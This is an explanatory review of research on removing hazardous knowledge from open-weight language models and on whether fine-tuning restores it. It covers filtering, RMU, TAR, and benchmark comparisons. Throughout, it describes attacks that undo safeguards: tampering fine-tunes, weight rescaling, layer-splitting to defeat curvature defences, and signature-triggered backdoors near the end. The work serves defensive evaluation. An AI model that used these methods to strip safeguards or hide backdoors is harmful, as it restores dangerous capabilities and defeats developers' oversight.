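Moonshot argues that open models improve security because they let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Both these organisations and attackers want the model to find flaws. A developer who removed enough coding data to get a low hacking score might therefore make the model much less useful to defenders, and to programmers generally.

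Governments can distinguish capabilities by their use more easily than developers can. In October 2026, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating and mutating malware, but only restrictions on exporting tools that help people find vulnerabilities. A regulator can apply that distinction to products, but a developer who tried to apply it to training data would have to find documents that teach attack without teaching vulnerability discovery. Judging by the Kimi figures, removing those documents may not change the skill very much.

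For dual-use skills, reporting a trade-off would be more informative than announcing a removal. The developer could train or edit several versions of a model, each with a wider boundary around what is removed, and publish each version's hazardous and useful scores before and after a stated attack. Moonshot's comparison supplies two points for the hazardous score, and Maier suggests asking other developers for the same figures. The choice between versions would also depend on how fast fine-tuning restores what each one lacks. If no version is both safe enough and useful enough, the developer can't make the model fit for open release by changing what it knows, and would have to keep the weights private and control who uses it.

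## Whether removing information makes relearning slow

If a developer matches the retrained reference perfectly, the edited biology model is exactly as hard to re-teach as a model that never read the hazardous papers. That is reassuring only if such a model learns the subject slowly. The definitions disagree most sharply on this point. Indistinguishability and a restoration-cost ratio of 1 both treat the never-taught model as the standard, but under a definition with an attack budget, that same model would fail if it learned quickly. Experiments with filtered training data suggest that a model's lack of knowledge slows an attacker down, though a mathematical argument from October 2026 shows that it doesn't have to.

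### Models that never read the hazardous papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch that differed only in their data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One model's data was unfiltered, while the filtered models' data left out documents close to the biology that WMDP tests, which is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

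Both filters searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, 8–9% of the total. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it sent the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. This roughly halved the share removed at that stage. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

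The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored at chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout, whereas protections added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals on a forbidden subject. This is what one would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

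The filter and the attack drew on the same papers, so the filter was unusually well matched to this test. The longer 2025 version of *Deep Ignorance* puts the attack at about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost a tiny fraction of the $1 million that OpenAI allowed its imagined adversary. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

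A different attack got further in far fewer steps. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted how many training steps various models needed to score 60% on WMDP's biology questions. The strongly filtered model had not reached that score after 510 steps with gentle training settings, but it took only about 126 with more aggressive ones. Models treated with RMU and TAR took about 23 and 66 steps respectively with the aggressive settings, and an ordinary Llama model took 10. Filtering still gave the most protection of these methods, but by a much smaller margin than in *Deep Ignorance*.

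The two studies scored the models differently, which explains some of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biology test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. A model can therefore approach 60% on the full test partly by learning how the questions are written.

Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary, as the argument about tigers and stripes predicts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers point out that an adversary who can search for the right passage may not need the model much.

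They suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of documents. That would fit the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, where leaving out security data removed only a small part of a skill that general programming data also teaches.

### Filtering tokens and confining knowledge

Dropping a whole document because of one hazardous paragraph wastes the rest of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their classifier had to read the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict the missing word.

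The researchers expressed the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error on medical text. To estimate the compute for the unfiltered model, they trained unfiltered models of several sizes, plotted their error on medical text against compute, and found where the line matched the filtered model's error.

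For the largest models in the study, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token filtering and about 30-fold for document filtering. The token-filtered model was thus about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. The 7,000 figure is probably rough. The smallest models, with 61 million weights, would have used something like a thousandth of the compute of the largest, so the figure seems to require extrapolating to less compute than any of the trained models used.

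The compute slowdown doesn't involve an attack, so Rathi and Radford tested relearning separately. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model, using the fastest learning rate they found for each. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model edited with RMU, and the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. Relearning therefore took about 9 times as many tokens after token filtering as after document filtering, although the compute slowdowns for the two filtering methods differ by a factor of more than 200. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning to relearn, relative to their pretraining.

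Shilov and colleagues designed their method to account for filtering mistakes. They note that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier, when set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, is wrong about more than half of those it flags. Their training program therefore sorts documents into three groups. Documents clearly about the hazardous subject change only a reserved set of weights. For documents clearly about something else, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Uncertain documents can change any of the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

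In a test on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the language to remove, the training data also included unlabelled Spanish text. This text still mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, presumably because they were already the best at Spanish. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. On Wikipedia, learning everything except biology took about 6% more compute with this method. The edited model needed as much biology text to relearn biology as a model trained on strictly filtered data, so a model can apparently train on the material to be removed and still be just as slow to relearn it.

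### No information, and one step to learn

All these results concern particular models and particular attacks. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, asked whether the absence of information can ever guarantee slow relearning. They measured information as mutual information, the quantity that Deeb and Roger required to be zero:

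$$I(Y; Z) = \sum_{y,z} p(y,z)\, \log_2 \frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $Z$ is the model's output, and $p$ is a probability. If $Y$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ and $Z$ always equals $Y$, the sum is one bit. The sum is zero if $Z$ is the same whatever the correct answer is, because the fraction is then always 1 and its logarithm is 0. In that case, nobody can learn anything about $Y$ from $Z$.

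Relearning time is the number of training updates that an attack needs:

$$\tau = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le c\,\}$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ updates, $L$ for the error on the hazardous task, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the attack's random choices, and $c$ for the error at which the capability counts as restored. A relearning-time certificate is a proof that $\tau$ is at least some stated number for every attack of a given kind. Rosati and colleagues looked for a certificate that relies only on mutual information and found that it can never promise more than one update.

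Their example is a model with a single weight $a$. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the correct answer is $X$ itself, and the model predicts $aX$. At release, $a = 0$. The model then outputs 0 for every input, so its output contains no information about the answer. Because $X^2 = 1$, the squared error is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

with a slope of $a - 1$. At $a = 0$ the slope is $-1$, and one update with a step size of 1 gives

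$$a_{\text{new}} = 0 - 1 \times (-1) = 1$$

The model now predicts $X$ perfectly. With a step size of 0.1, the same attack would take 19 updates to bring the error below 0.01, so even here the relearning time depends on the attacker's choices.

The example also covers perfect data filtering. Suppose the model has a second weight for some useful task, and training uses only safe data and never updates $a$. The finished weights then contain no information about the excluded data, but the attack still teaches the model the hazardous skill in a single update and leaves the useful skill unchanged.

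Learning is fast in the example with one weight and one step because the input already contains the answer, and the model only has to start using it. A language model trained on textbooks might be similar if a few hazardous papers mostly recombine ideas it has already learned. Marosi and Antal saw a mild form of this when models that had learned more about everything else needed less data to learn capital cities. The one-weight example shows that missing information alone doesn't prove relearning will be slow, though it can't show how fast a real model would learn a hazardous subject.

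A model can also keep all of the information without making relearning any faster. In another of Rosati and colleagues' examples, a model with one weight sees one hazardous example whose label is $+1$ or $-1$, followed by many safe examples that each pull the weight back towards zero. The weight shrinks but never changes sign, so anyone who inspects it can still tell what the label was. With step sizes of 0.5 and ten safe examples, fine-tuning to an error of 0.01 takes three updates, the same number as for a model that never saw the label.

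### The same function at a different speed

Two models can give identical answers to every question and still learn at different speeds, even when neither has anything hidden in it. Take a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, so that it computes $uvx$. Only the product $w = uv$ affects its answers. Training changes $u$ in proportion to $v$, and $v$ in proportion to $u$, so after one small step of size $\eta$ the product has moved by about

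$$\Delta w \approx -\eta\, g\,(u^2 + v^2)$$

where $g$ is the slope of the error with respect to $w$. With $u = v = 1$, the bracket equals 2. With $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, the product is still 1 and every answer is the same, but the bracket is about 100, so the second version learns 50 times as fast from the same data.

Language models contain many such pairs of weights. The attention layers, which determine how much each word affects the processing of other words, use certain sets of weights only after multiplying them together. Anyone who holds the weights can enlarge one set and shrink the other with almost no compute and no data. This doesn't change the mutual information, so a certificate based on it must hold for the fastest-relearning version of the model that an attacker can reach, not just for the version that the developer published.

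### Testing the filtered models again

Rosati and colleagues applied this kind of rescaling to the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned every weight on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions and held back the other 100. Each run lasted 293 updates and used plain gradient descent, which moves each weight against the slope. They did each run with three random seeds, which changed only the order of the questions.

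| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The sped-up filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions, and the slowed unfiltered model did worse than the filtered model as released. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights were written, and that filtering may offer little or no protection once this is accounted for.

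The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the researchers sped up relearning in the filtered model but only slowed it in the unfiltered one. A real attacker would speed up whichever model they had, and by the paper's own reasoning the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. Rescaling might have sped up the unfiltered model as much as the filtered one, in which case the original gap in relearning speed would have reappeared.

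Even without that help, the unfiltered model scored higher on the held-back questions, 60.0% to 54.0%. Those questions measure restored knowledge better, since a model can memorise the answers to questions it has trained on. But a six-point gap is too small to be conclusive. The released filtered model's 45.3% is also about the score from always choosing the longest answer, so the attack may have taught it nothing about biology.

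All four versions were trained at a single learning rate, and rescaling partly works by changing the effective learning rate of the rescaled layers. An attacker can often get a similar benefit by trying several rates. The formula for rescaling's effect is exact for plain gradient descent, and Rosati and colleagues say that other training methods need their own analysis. Their February experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately and would probably respond differently. The retest also lasted 293 updates, compared with 10,000 in the original attack. The retest shows that a step count measured at one setting can mislead, which is a good reason to distrust small differences between defences.

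A smaller experiment with a tiny language model comes closer to a fair search, because each version could use the best of three learning rates. The researchers taught the model to sort news stories into topics, then scrubbed its knowledge of two topics. In one run, the scrubbed model needed 280 updates to relearn them, but only 25 after rescaling. A copy of the same pretrained model that had never been taught to sort news needed about 75. By restoration cost, the scrubbed model therefore looked better than the never-taught copy before rescaling and about three times worse afterward. The researchers did not rescale the never-taught copy, so its fastest time is unknown.

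### A relative promise

None of this contradicts the fine-tuning bound, under which an attack can be only slightly more likely to succeed on the edited model than on a retrained one. The bound doesn't limit how likely the attack is to succeed on the retrained model. In the example with one weight, deletion is exact because the edited model and the retrained reference both have $a = 0$. The attack succeeds on both in a single update, so the bound holds but provides no protection against relearning.

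The bound also holds if an attacker rescales the model before fine-tuning it, because it covers every attack on the weights. If a developer published a rescaled version that learns unusually fast and that retraining would never produce, the model would fail the definition because its weights would be easy to tell apart from retrained ones. Output-space indistinguishability doesn't rule out such a model, because rescaled versions give the same answers however fast they learn.

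A tester measuring the restoration-cost ratio should also try the rescaling attack on both the edited model and the comparison model.

Whether a lack of hazardous knowledge slows an attacker depends on the reference model. In the models tested so far, leaving hazardous material out of the training data has usually made relearning slower than removing it after training.

### Guarantees based on curvature

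The shape of the error surface might guarantee slow relearning even if missing information can't. For example, the surface could be a long valley with a curvature of 10,000 across it and 1 along its length. Gradient descent with a fixed step size above $2/10{,}000$ would overshoot the valley floor by more with each update. With a step size of $1/10{,}000$, each update removes only a 10,000th of the remaining distance along the valley, so halving that distance takes about 6,900 updates.

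The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, $\kappa$. Several defences try to make it as large as possible for hazardous training data, on the strength of a standard result:

$$\lVert\theta_t - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t} \lVert\theta_0 - \theta^*\rVert^2$$

where $\theta^*$ is the lowest point. As Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out, the inequality runs the wrong way for a defender. It limits how much distance can remain after $t$ updates, so it promises the attacker a minimum speed and says nothing about a maximum. In the valley above, an attacker whose only error lies along the steep direction finishes in one update, despite a condition number of 10,000.

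Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower limit on how long an attack takes, which shows that a large condition number and small gradients both slow it. Their method, BECON, therefore also flattens the error surface around the released weights, so that the first hazardous examples barely change them. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped error surface, with known positive limits on its curvature everywhere, and an attacker who uses plain gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size. Language models don't have bowl-shaped error surfaces, and attackers rarely train that way. The limit also depends on the gradients at every point along the attacker's path, while the flattening applies only near the start.

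*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes another way to shrink the gradients at release. The method finds internal units that would help a model learn the forbidden skill and pushes their inputs into a range where the units barely respond to change, so very little of the training signal passes through. This protection also depends on the weights at the start of training, and an attacker who has the weights can change them before then.

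Rosati and colleagues had already studied the limits of such defences in their February paper. Their method, SpecDef, makes a few layers stretch their inputs much more strongly in certain directions, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. The model performs as well as before, but the curvature of its loss becomes so extreme that ordinary fine-tuning either breaks the model or changes it too slowly to matter. At high enough strength, SpecDef withstood every learning rate they tried on an 8-billion-weight model, as well as several training methods designed to cope with difficult curvature. It blocks harmless fine-tuning equally well, which removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

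An informed attacker can provably undo this defence by adding layers that spread one huge stretch over several ordinary ones, so that a factor of a million becomes three factors of 100. The number of extra layers grows only with the logarithm of the defender's factor, so the attacker needs just a few more layers when that factor is ten times as large. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, restoring normal training made the model 4 to 10 times as large. At the top of that range, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

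The proof covers any method that can make training arbitrarily slow by raising curvature, provided that the inputs are bounded and the parts of the network other than its weight matrices don't amplify signals much. Rosati and colleagues rule out these methods as security against a capable adversary, but still see a use for them against accidents, such as a business unintentionally removing a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

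A provider can avoid the proof's conclusion by denying the attacker control over some of the weights. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes that the provider leaves most of a model open but protects a small safety-critical part, for example by freezing or encrypting it. Its threat model excludes anyone who deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the protected part, on the grounds that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. It may well cost more, but a developer who relies on the exclusion has to show that the extra cost exceeds the adversary's budget.

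## Whether any method meets these definitions, and whether tests can show it

A developer who finds a dangerous skill in a finished model would usually rather edit it out than retrain the model. So far, no editing method has met the strictest definition, equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, in a language model of practical size. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed three families of methods in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found none that meets it. A definition based on an attack budget is less strict, and a few edited models have withstood small attacks. How strongly this supports a claim of removal depends on how strong the attacks were and on what else could have kept the models' scores low.

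### WMDP and RMU

Much of this research relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with RMU. WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity, and a set on chemistry. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons, as a proxy for the ability to make or use one.

RMU is short for representation misdirection for unlearning. As a language model reads, each layer turns every token $t$ into a list of numbers $h(t)$, which the next layer works on. RMU picks a random direction $u$ and trains the model to minimise

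$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\sum_t \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[\sum_t \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\Big]$$

where $h_0(t)$ is what the original model would have computed, $c$ sets the size of the random signal, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect other text. On hazardous text, the model learns to replace its own signal with a meaningless one, so the later layers have little to work with. On other text, the signal should stay as it was. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for losing the knowledge.

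*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. It scored 29.9% on the biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original model, and lost only one point on the general exam MMLU. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which contains no hazardous biology, brought the biology score back to 61.6%. Cancelling the effect of the edit on the model's internal signals restored the full score without changing any weights. Neither attack could have taught the model the answers, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

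For comparison, they trained the same model to refuse hazardous questions. The ten examples raised that model's score from 27.9% to 57.0%, so RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training. Li and colleagues had designed RMU for adversaries who can only query a model, and had themselves reported that fine-tuning on the forget set defeats it.

### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight editing methods by using each to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the same 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. They saved eight versions of the model while applying each method and added a public TAR model, for a total of 65 edited models. They attacked every one in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model itself by disturbing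 its internal signals, deleting weights or fine-tuning it. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples.

They also gave each model an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{\text{drop in hazardous score} - \text{drop in general ability}}{\text{drop needed to reach chance}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model guesses at random on hazardous biology and has lost no general ability. The measure of general ability combines two multiple-choice exams with MT-Bench, a test of long written answers that counts for half. The table shows the best version from each of five of the methods.

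| Method | WMDP biology after editing | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Tampering restored 40 points after circuit breaking, a method that would have seemed close to perfect to a tester who tried only prompts. It restored between 31 and 47 points for every method except TAR, and for six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step on 64 examples restored more than 25.

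TAR kept its hazardous score low but was barely usable. It lowered the biology score by 42 points and general ability by 38, which gives $(0.42 - 0.38)/0.45 \approx 0.09$. Most of the damage was to written answers, as measured by MT-Bench, where the score fell from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10. MMLU fell by only ten points, probably because choosing a letter doesn't require fluent writing. The attack was also short. Rosati and colleagues later got a TAR model to 60% on WMDP biology in about 66 steps, four times the limit Che and colleagues had set.

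Tampering is a useful test even for a model whose weights will stay private. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much capability as the best prompt attack. When the UK AI Security Institute contributed prompt attacks that most of the team had never seen, this held for 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might recover.

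### How long TAR lasts

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked TAR for 500 steps by default and reported that it could resist up to 5,000. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), outside researchers tested the public TAR and RepNoise models using only the kinds of attack that each defence was meant to withstand. Small changes made the defences much less effective, including shuffling the training examples, using another implementation of the same training program, slightly altering the settings, and changing how the test presented its questions.

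The original RepNoise evaluation used the examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. An adversary can shuffle them and try again. If one attempt in five succeeds, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that TAR's resistance varied under parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, and under some learning rates not used in its training.

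A larger comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion, although it measured refusals rather than knowledge. It subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests, all 21 models ended above 0.74. Five of them had special defences, including a version of TAR trained to keep refusing. The paper also cites a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while in outside tests the best defences last several hundred.

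Some attacks involve no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two well-known, low-resource ones on models protected against harmful fine-tuning. Attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. A budget that limits only the number of fine-tuning steps would not cover these attacks.

### Refused facts and collapsing skills

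Proud and Fram, of the developer Reflection AI, looked for an edit that a developer could make after a test had flagged a dangerous capability. The edit had to withstand attacks and leave neighbouring skills intact. They tested methods on harmless stand-ins for such capabilities, mainly geography, film directors and programming in Perl, and found none that was good enough.

Their models could often pick out correct answers that they no longer produced. The model that refused every geography question is one example, and the models with the deepest RMU edits are a more extreme one. Their accuracy at choosing the right completion fell to between 47% and 60%, but when the researchers asked whether each candidate was correct, yes or no, these models rated the true answer highest every time, in all eight runs. All 24 RMU versions in this experiment also damaged other skills more than the researchers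 allowed.

The film experiment used a defence meant to mislead attackers about which internal signal controls refusal. In the five models that passed the initial checks, an attack cut refusals from nearly 100% to 3% or less. The models then named the right director at most 46% of the time, compared with 57–61% for models without the defence. This looks like partial protection, but the models ranked the right director first among four in 94–99% of cases. The gap between naming and ranking is only suggestive, because the two tests used different questions and the researchers had kept only attacks that left ranking accuracy high. The attack also targeted refusals, and one that targeted the facts might have recovered more.

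The result was different for Perl. The researchers applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and ran the Perl programs the model wrote for 33 problems. Before editing, 93.9% of the programs worked. That figure declined slowly to 45.5% at step 367, then fell to 11.4% over the next six steps.

Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop after the target skill has gone but before related skills decline. RepNoise was even more abrupt, with much of the drop coming in a single step in each of eight runs. Later versions of the model lost 20–25 percentage points in Bash, where the limit was ten. Monitoring the probability that the model gave to correct Perl code could not replace running its programs, because at the same drop in probability, RepNoise models had lost most of their Perl skill while models edited with another method, NPO, had lost only 8–15%.

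Editing fewer layers gave more control. With a single layer, all five runs removed about half of the Perl skill without exceeding the limits on damage. With more layers, at most two runs in five did so. But the five single-layer edits were the ones after which training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost skill. No setting tested was both precise and durable. The runs also differed in which layers they changed and in the effective strength of the edit, so the number of layers may not fully explain the results.

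They then tried stopping the all-layer edit partway through. In three of five runs, Bash skill fell too far before Perl skill had fallen far enough. When they added Bash to the retain set, this happened in all five new runs.

### Updates lost in the saved file

Rounding the weights when saving them could also undo part of a gentle edit. In early Perl runs, the copy in the training program seemed to have lost 2.3 to 7.2 times as much Perl ability as the saved file, judging by the probability each assigned to correct code.

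After the gentlest attack with eight examples, 82% of the recovered Perl skill disappeared in the lower-precision test (95% confidence interval 51% to 107%). These tests changed the precision of both the stored weights and the arithmetic, so rounding the stored weights may not explain the whole effect.

Counting how many weights have changed cannot replace testing a model's behaviour. In another experiment, Proud and Fram fine-tuned small models to stop refusing, and rounding erased 37–41% of the intended weight changes. This had little effect on behaviour, as the number of harmful requests that succeeded out of 200 attempts shifted by at most eight.

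All of these experiments used models with between 67 million and 8 billion weights, and none involved real weapons knowledge. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Larger models may relearn faster, as Rathi and Radford found with medicine. But building a weapon takes many connected steps, and Proud and Fram suggest, though they have not yet tested it, that breaking the links between steps may work better than erasing single facts.

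### Reports of better resistance

Some papers published in 2026 report much better results, but against attacks with narrow limits. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* tests its method on Zephyr-7B with up to 150 fine-tuning updates of 16 examples each. After 125 updates, the protected model scored 34.1% on WMDP biology, compared with 65.4% for the unprotected one.

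However, plain RMU scored 34.8% under the same attack, and all nine methods in the comparison stayed at 40% or below. Łucki and colleagues had undone RMU on the same base model using ten unrelated examples. The two RMU versions came from different training runs, which may explain part of the difference, but the more likely explanation is that the newer attack was too weak to distinguish durable edits from fragile ones.

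The gradient-sealing method also had to stop models from learning new facts about fictitious authors. For the largest model, with 9 billion weights, this worked only if the attacker trained on the same facts the defender had prepared for. Five passes through those facts raised the extraction score to 45%, compared with 91% for an unprotected model. With other facts about the same authors, the protected model reached 93%, so the defence had no effect. A real adversary is unlikely to use only the defender's examples.

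Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why edits are so easy to undo. A model's internal signals vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in the many others. Existing methods mostly change the signals in the few dominant directions, and relearning quickly reverses those changes. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that an attack reverses in direction $k$ is about

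$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction, $T$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. Their method, MCU, therefore directs the edit towards the minor directions.

They attacked the models with Deeb and Roger's test, which scores only questions left out of the attacker's training data. With their strongest combination of techniques, the score on the hacking questions rose from 25.9% to only 31.6%, while with the same basic method and no additions it ended at 55.8%. Most of the improvement came from CIR, an existing technique, which held the score to 37.2% on its own. MCU on its own held it to 52.0%.

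This is good evidence that little of the tested knowledge was easy to recover. It is weaker evidence about what an adversary who has the missing answers could recover. More attack steps would also recover more under the formula, although Xiao and colleagues argue that the attacker's updates in the minor directions tend to cancel out.

Developers rarely report tests of this kind for the models they publish. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release.

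### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack refutes a claim of removal, provided that the attack didn't itself teach the capability, but a failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because a different attack might succeed. RMU seemed to pass several early tests. A technique for reading a model's answer from its intermediate layers scored 31.8% on the RMU model, not far above chance, and 48.2% on the refusal-trained model. Judged by that technique alone, RMU had removed much more than refusal training. Researchers had also reported that an automated search for adversarial prompts failed against RMU, but when Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to the way RMU works, it raised accuracy to 53.9%.

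Resistance to one attack may not carry over to another. Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing when an attacker removes the internal signal for refusal. Under that attack, the models still refused 89–100% of the time. But eight steps of fine-tuning, the smallest amount measured, made all of them comply.

A failure still counts for something, and Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much. Let $p$ be the tester's initial probability that the capability is still in the weights, and let $s$ be the chance that the attack would reveal it if it were. If the attack never succeeds on a model that lacks the capability, then after a failure the probability is

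$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If the probability that the capability remains starts at 50%, a failed attack lowers it to 9% when the attack recovers hidden capabilities nine times out of ten, but only to 44% when it does so one time in five. Nobody knows this success rate, $s$, for a new defence. The attack's record against older defences is a guide, but the new one may hide the capability in a way that the attack was not built to find.

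Repeating the calculation for ten failed attacks would exaggerate the evidence if the attacks resemble one another, so a tester learns more from a few different attacks than from many variants of one. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the success of their eleven attacks.

### Telling absence from refusal and damage

A model can score badly on a hazardous subject because it lacks the knowledge, because it refuses to answer, or because the edit has damaged the model more generally. Refusal is the easiest of these to rule out on a multiple-choice test. Łucki and colleagues scored the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what it would have written.

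To detect damage, testers need to measure other skills, including writing, since TAR's poor fluency barely showed in its exam results. They also need to check that the model can still learn, because if the edit has slowed all learning, fine-tuning will fail to restore the hazardous skill. Proud and Fram checked this in one experiment by teaching their models eight invented facts. The edited models learned five, and the original learned six.

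The most informative comparison is with a similar model that never learned the subject, because it shows how much the attack teaches. Proud and Fram took a model with 67 million weights and reset the numbers that represented 140 words, mostly names. Its recall of facts about them fell to 6%. Copying in the corresponding numbers from another model raised recall to 82%, but doing the same to a model trained without those names raised its recall from 3% to 60%. Much of the apparent recovery may therefore have come from the copied numbers rather than from facts that survived elsewhere in the weights.

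Editing random parts of a model can test whether a removal method has really found where the knowledge is. The PISCES method changes internal features that seem to represent a concept, such as Harry Potter. The edited models resisted attacks that restored the knowledge in most of the comparable RMU models. But when Proud and Fram made the same kind of change to randomly chosen features, several of those models resisted too, so the resistance may have come from the kind of change rather than its location.

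Testers should also confirm that their attack can undo an edit known to be fragile. In an experiment with another method for locating knowledge, Proud and Fram found that their attack recovered less than half of what RMU had removed from the same model. They did not use the attack on the new method because they could have learned nothing from another failure. The gradient-sealing results would be more convincing if the attack had first undone RMU.

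Even a well-controlled experiment is limited by how well it measures the hazard. Qi and colleagues observed that WMDP accuracy can be unrelated to whether a model has lost a given kind of weapons knowledge, so a developer who relies on that test alone could draw the wrong conclusion.

### Why inspecting the weights cannot settle it

Cryptography gives a reason to think that no method of examining weights from an arbitrary source can certify that nothing dangerous remains in them and so make attacks on the model unnecessary.

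The argument uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. Suppose a dishonest developer builds a signature check into a model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model shows a hidden behaviour, and otherwise it acts exactly like a clean model. A tester would have to forge a signature to discover the behaviour by asking questions, and signature schemes are designed to prevent forgery.

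Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that someone can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. An expert who reads the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, but still couldn't trigger the backdoor. For certain simple networks, they proved the stronger result that no feasible computation can distinguish a network with a backdoor from a clean one, even given the complete weights and all the training data, as long as some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

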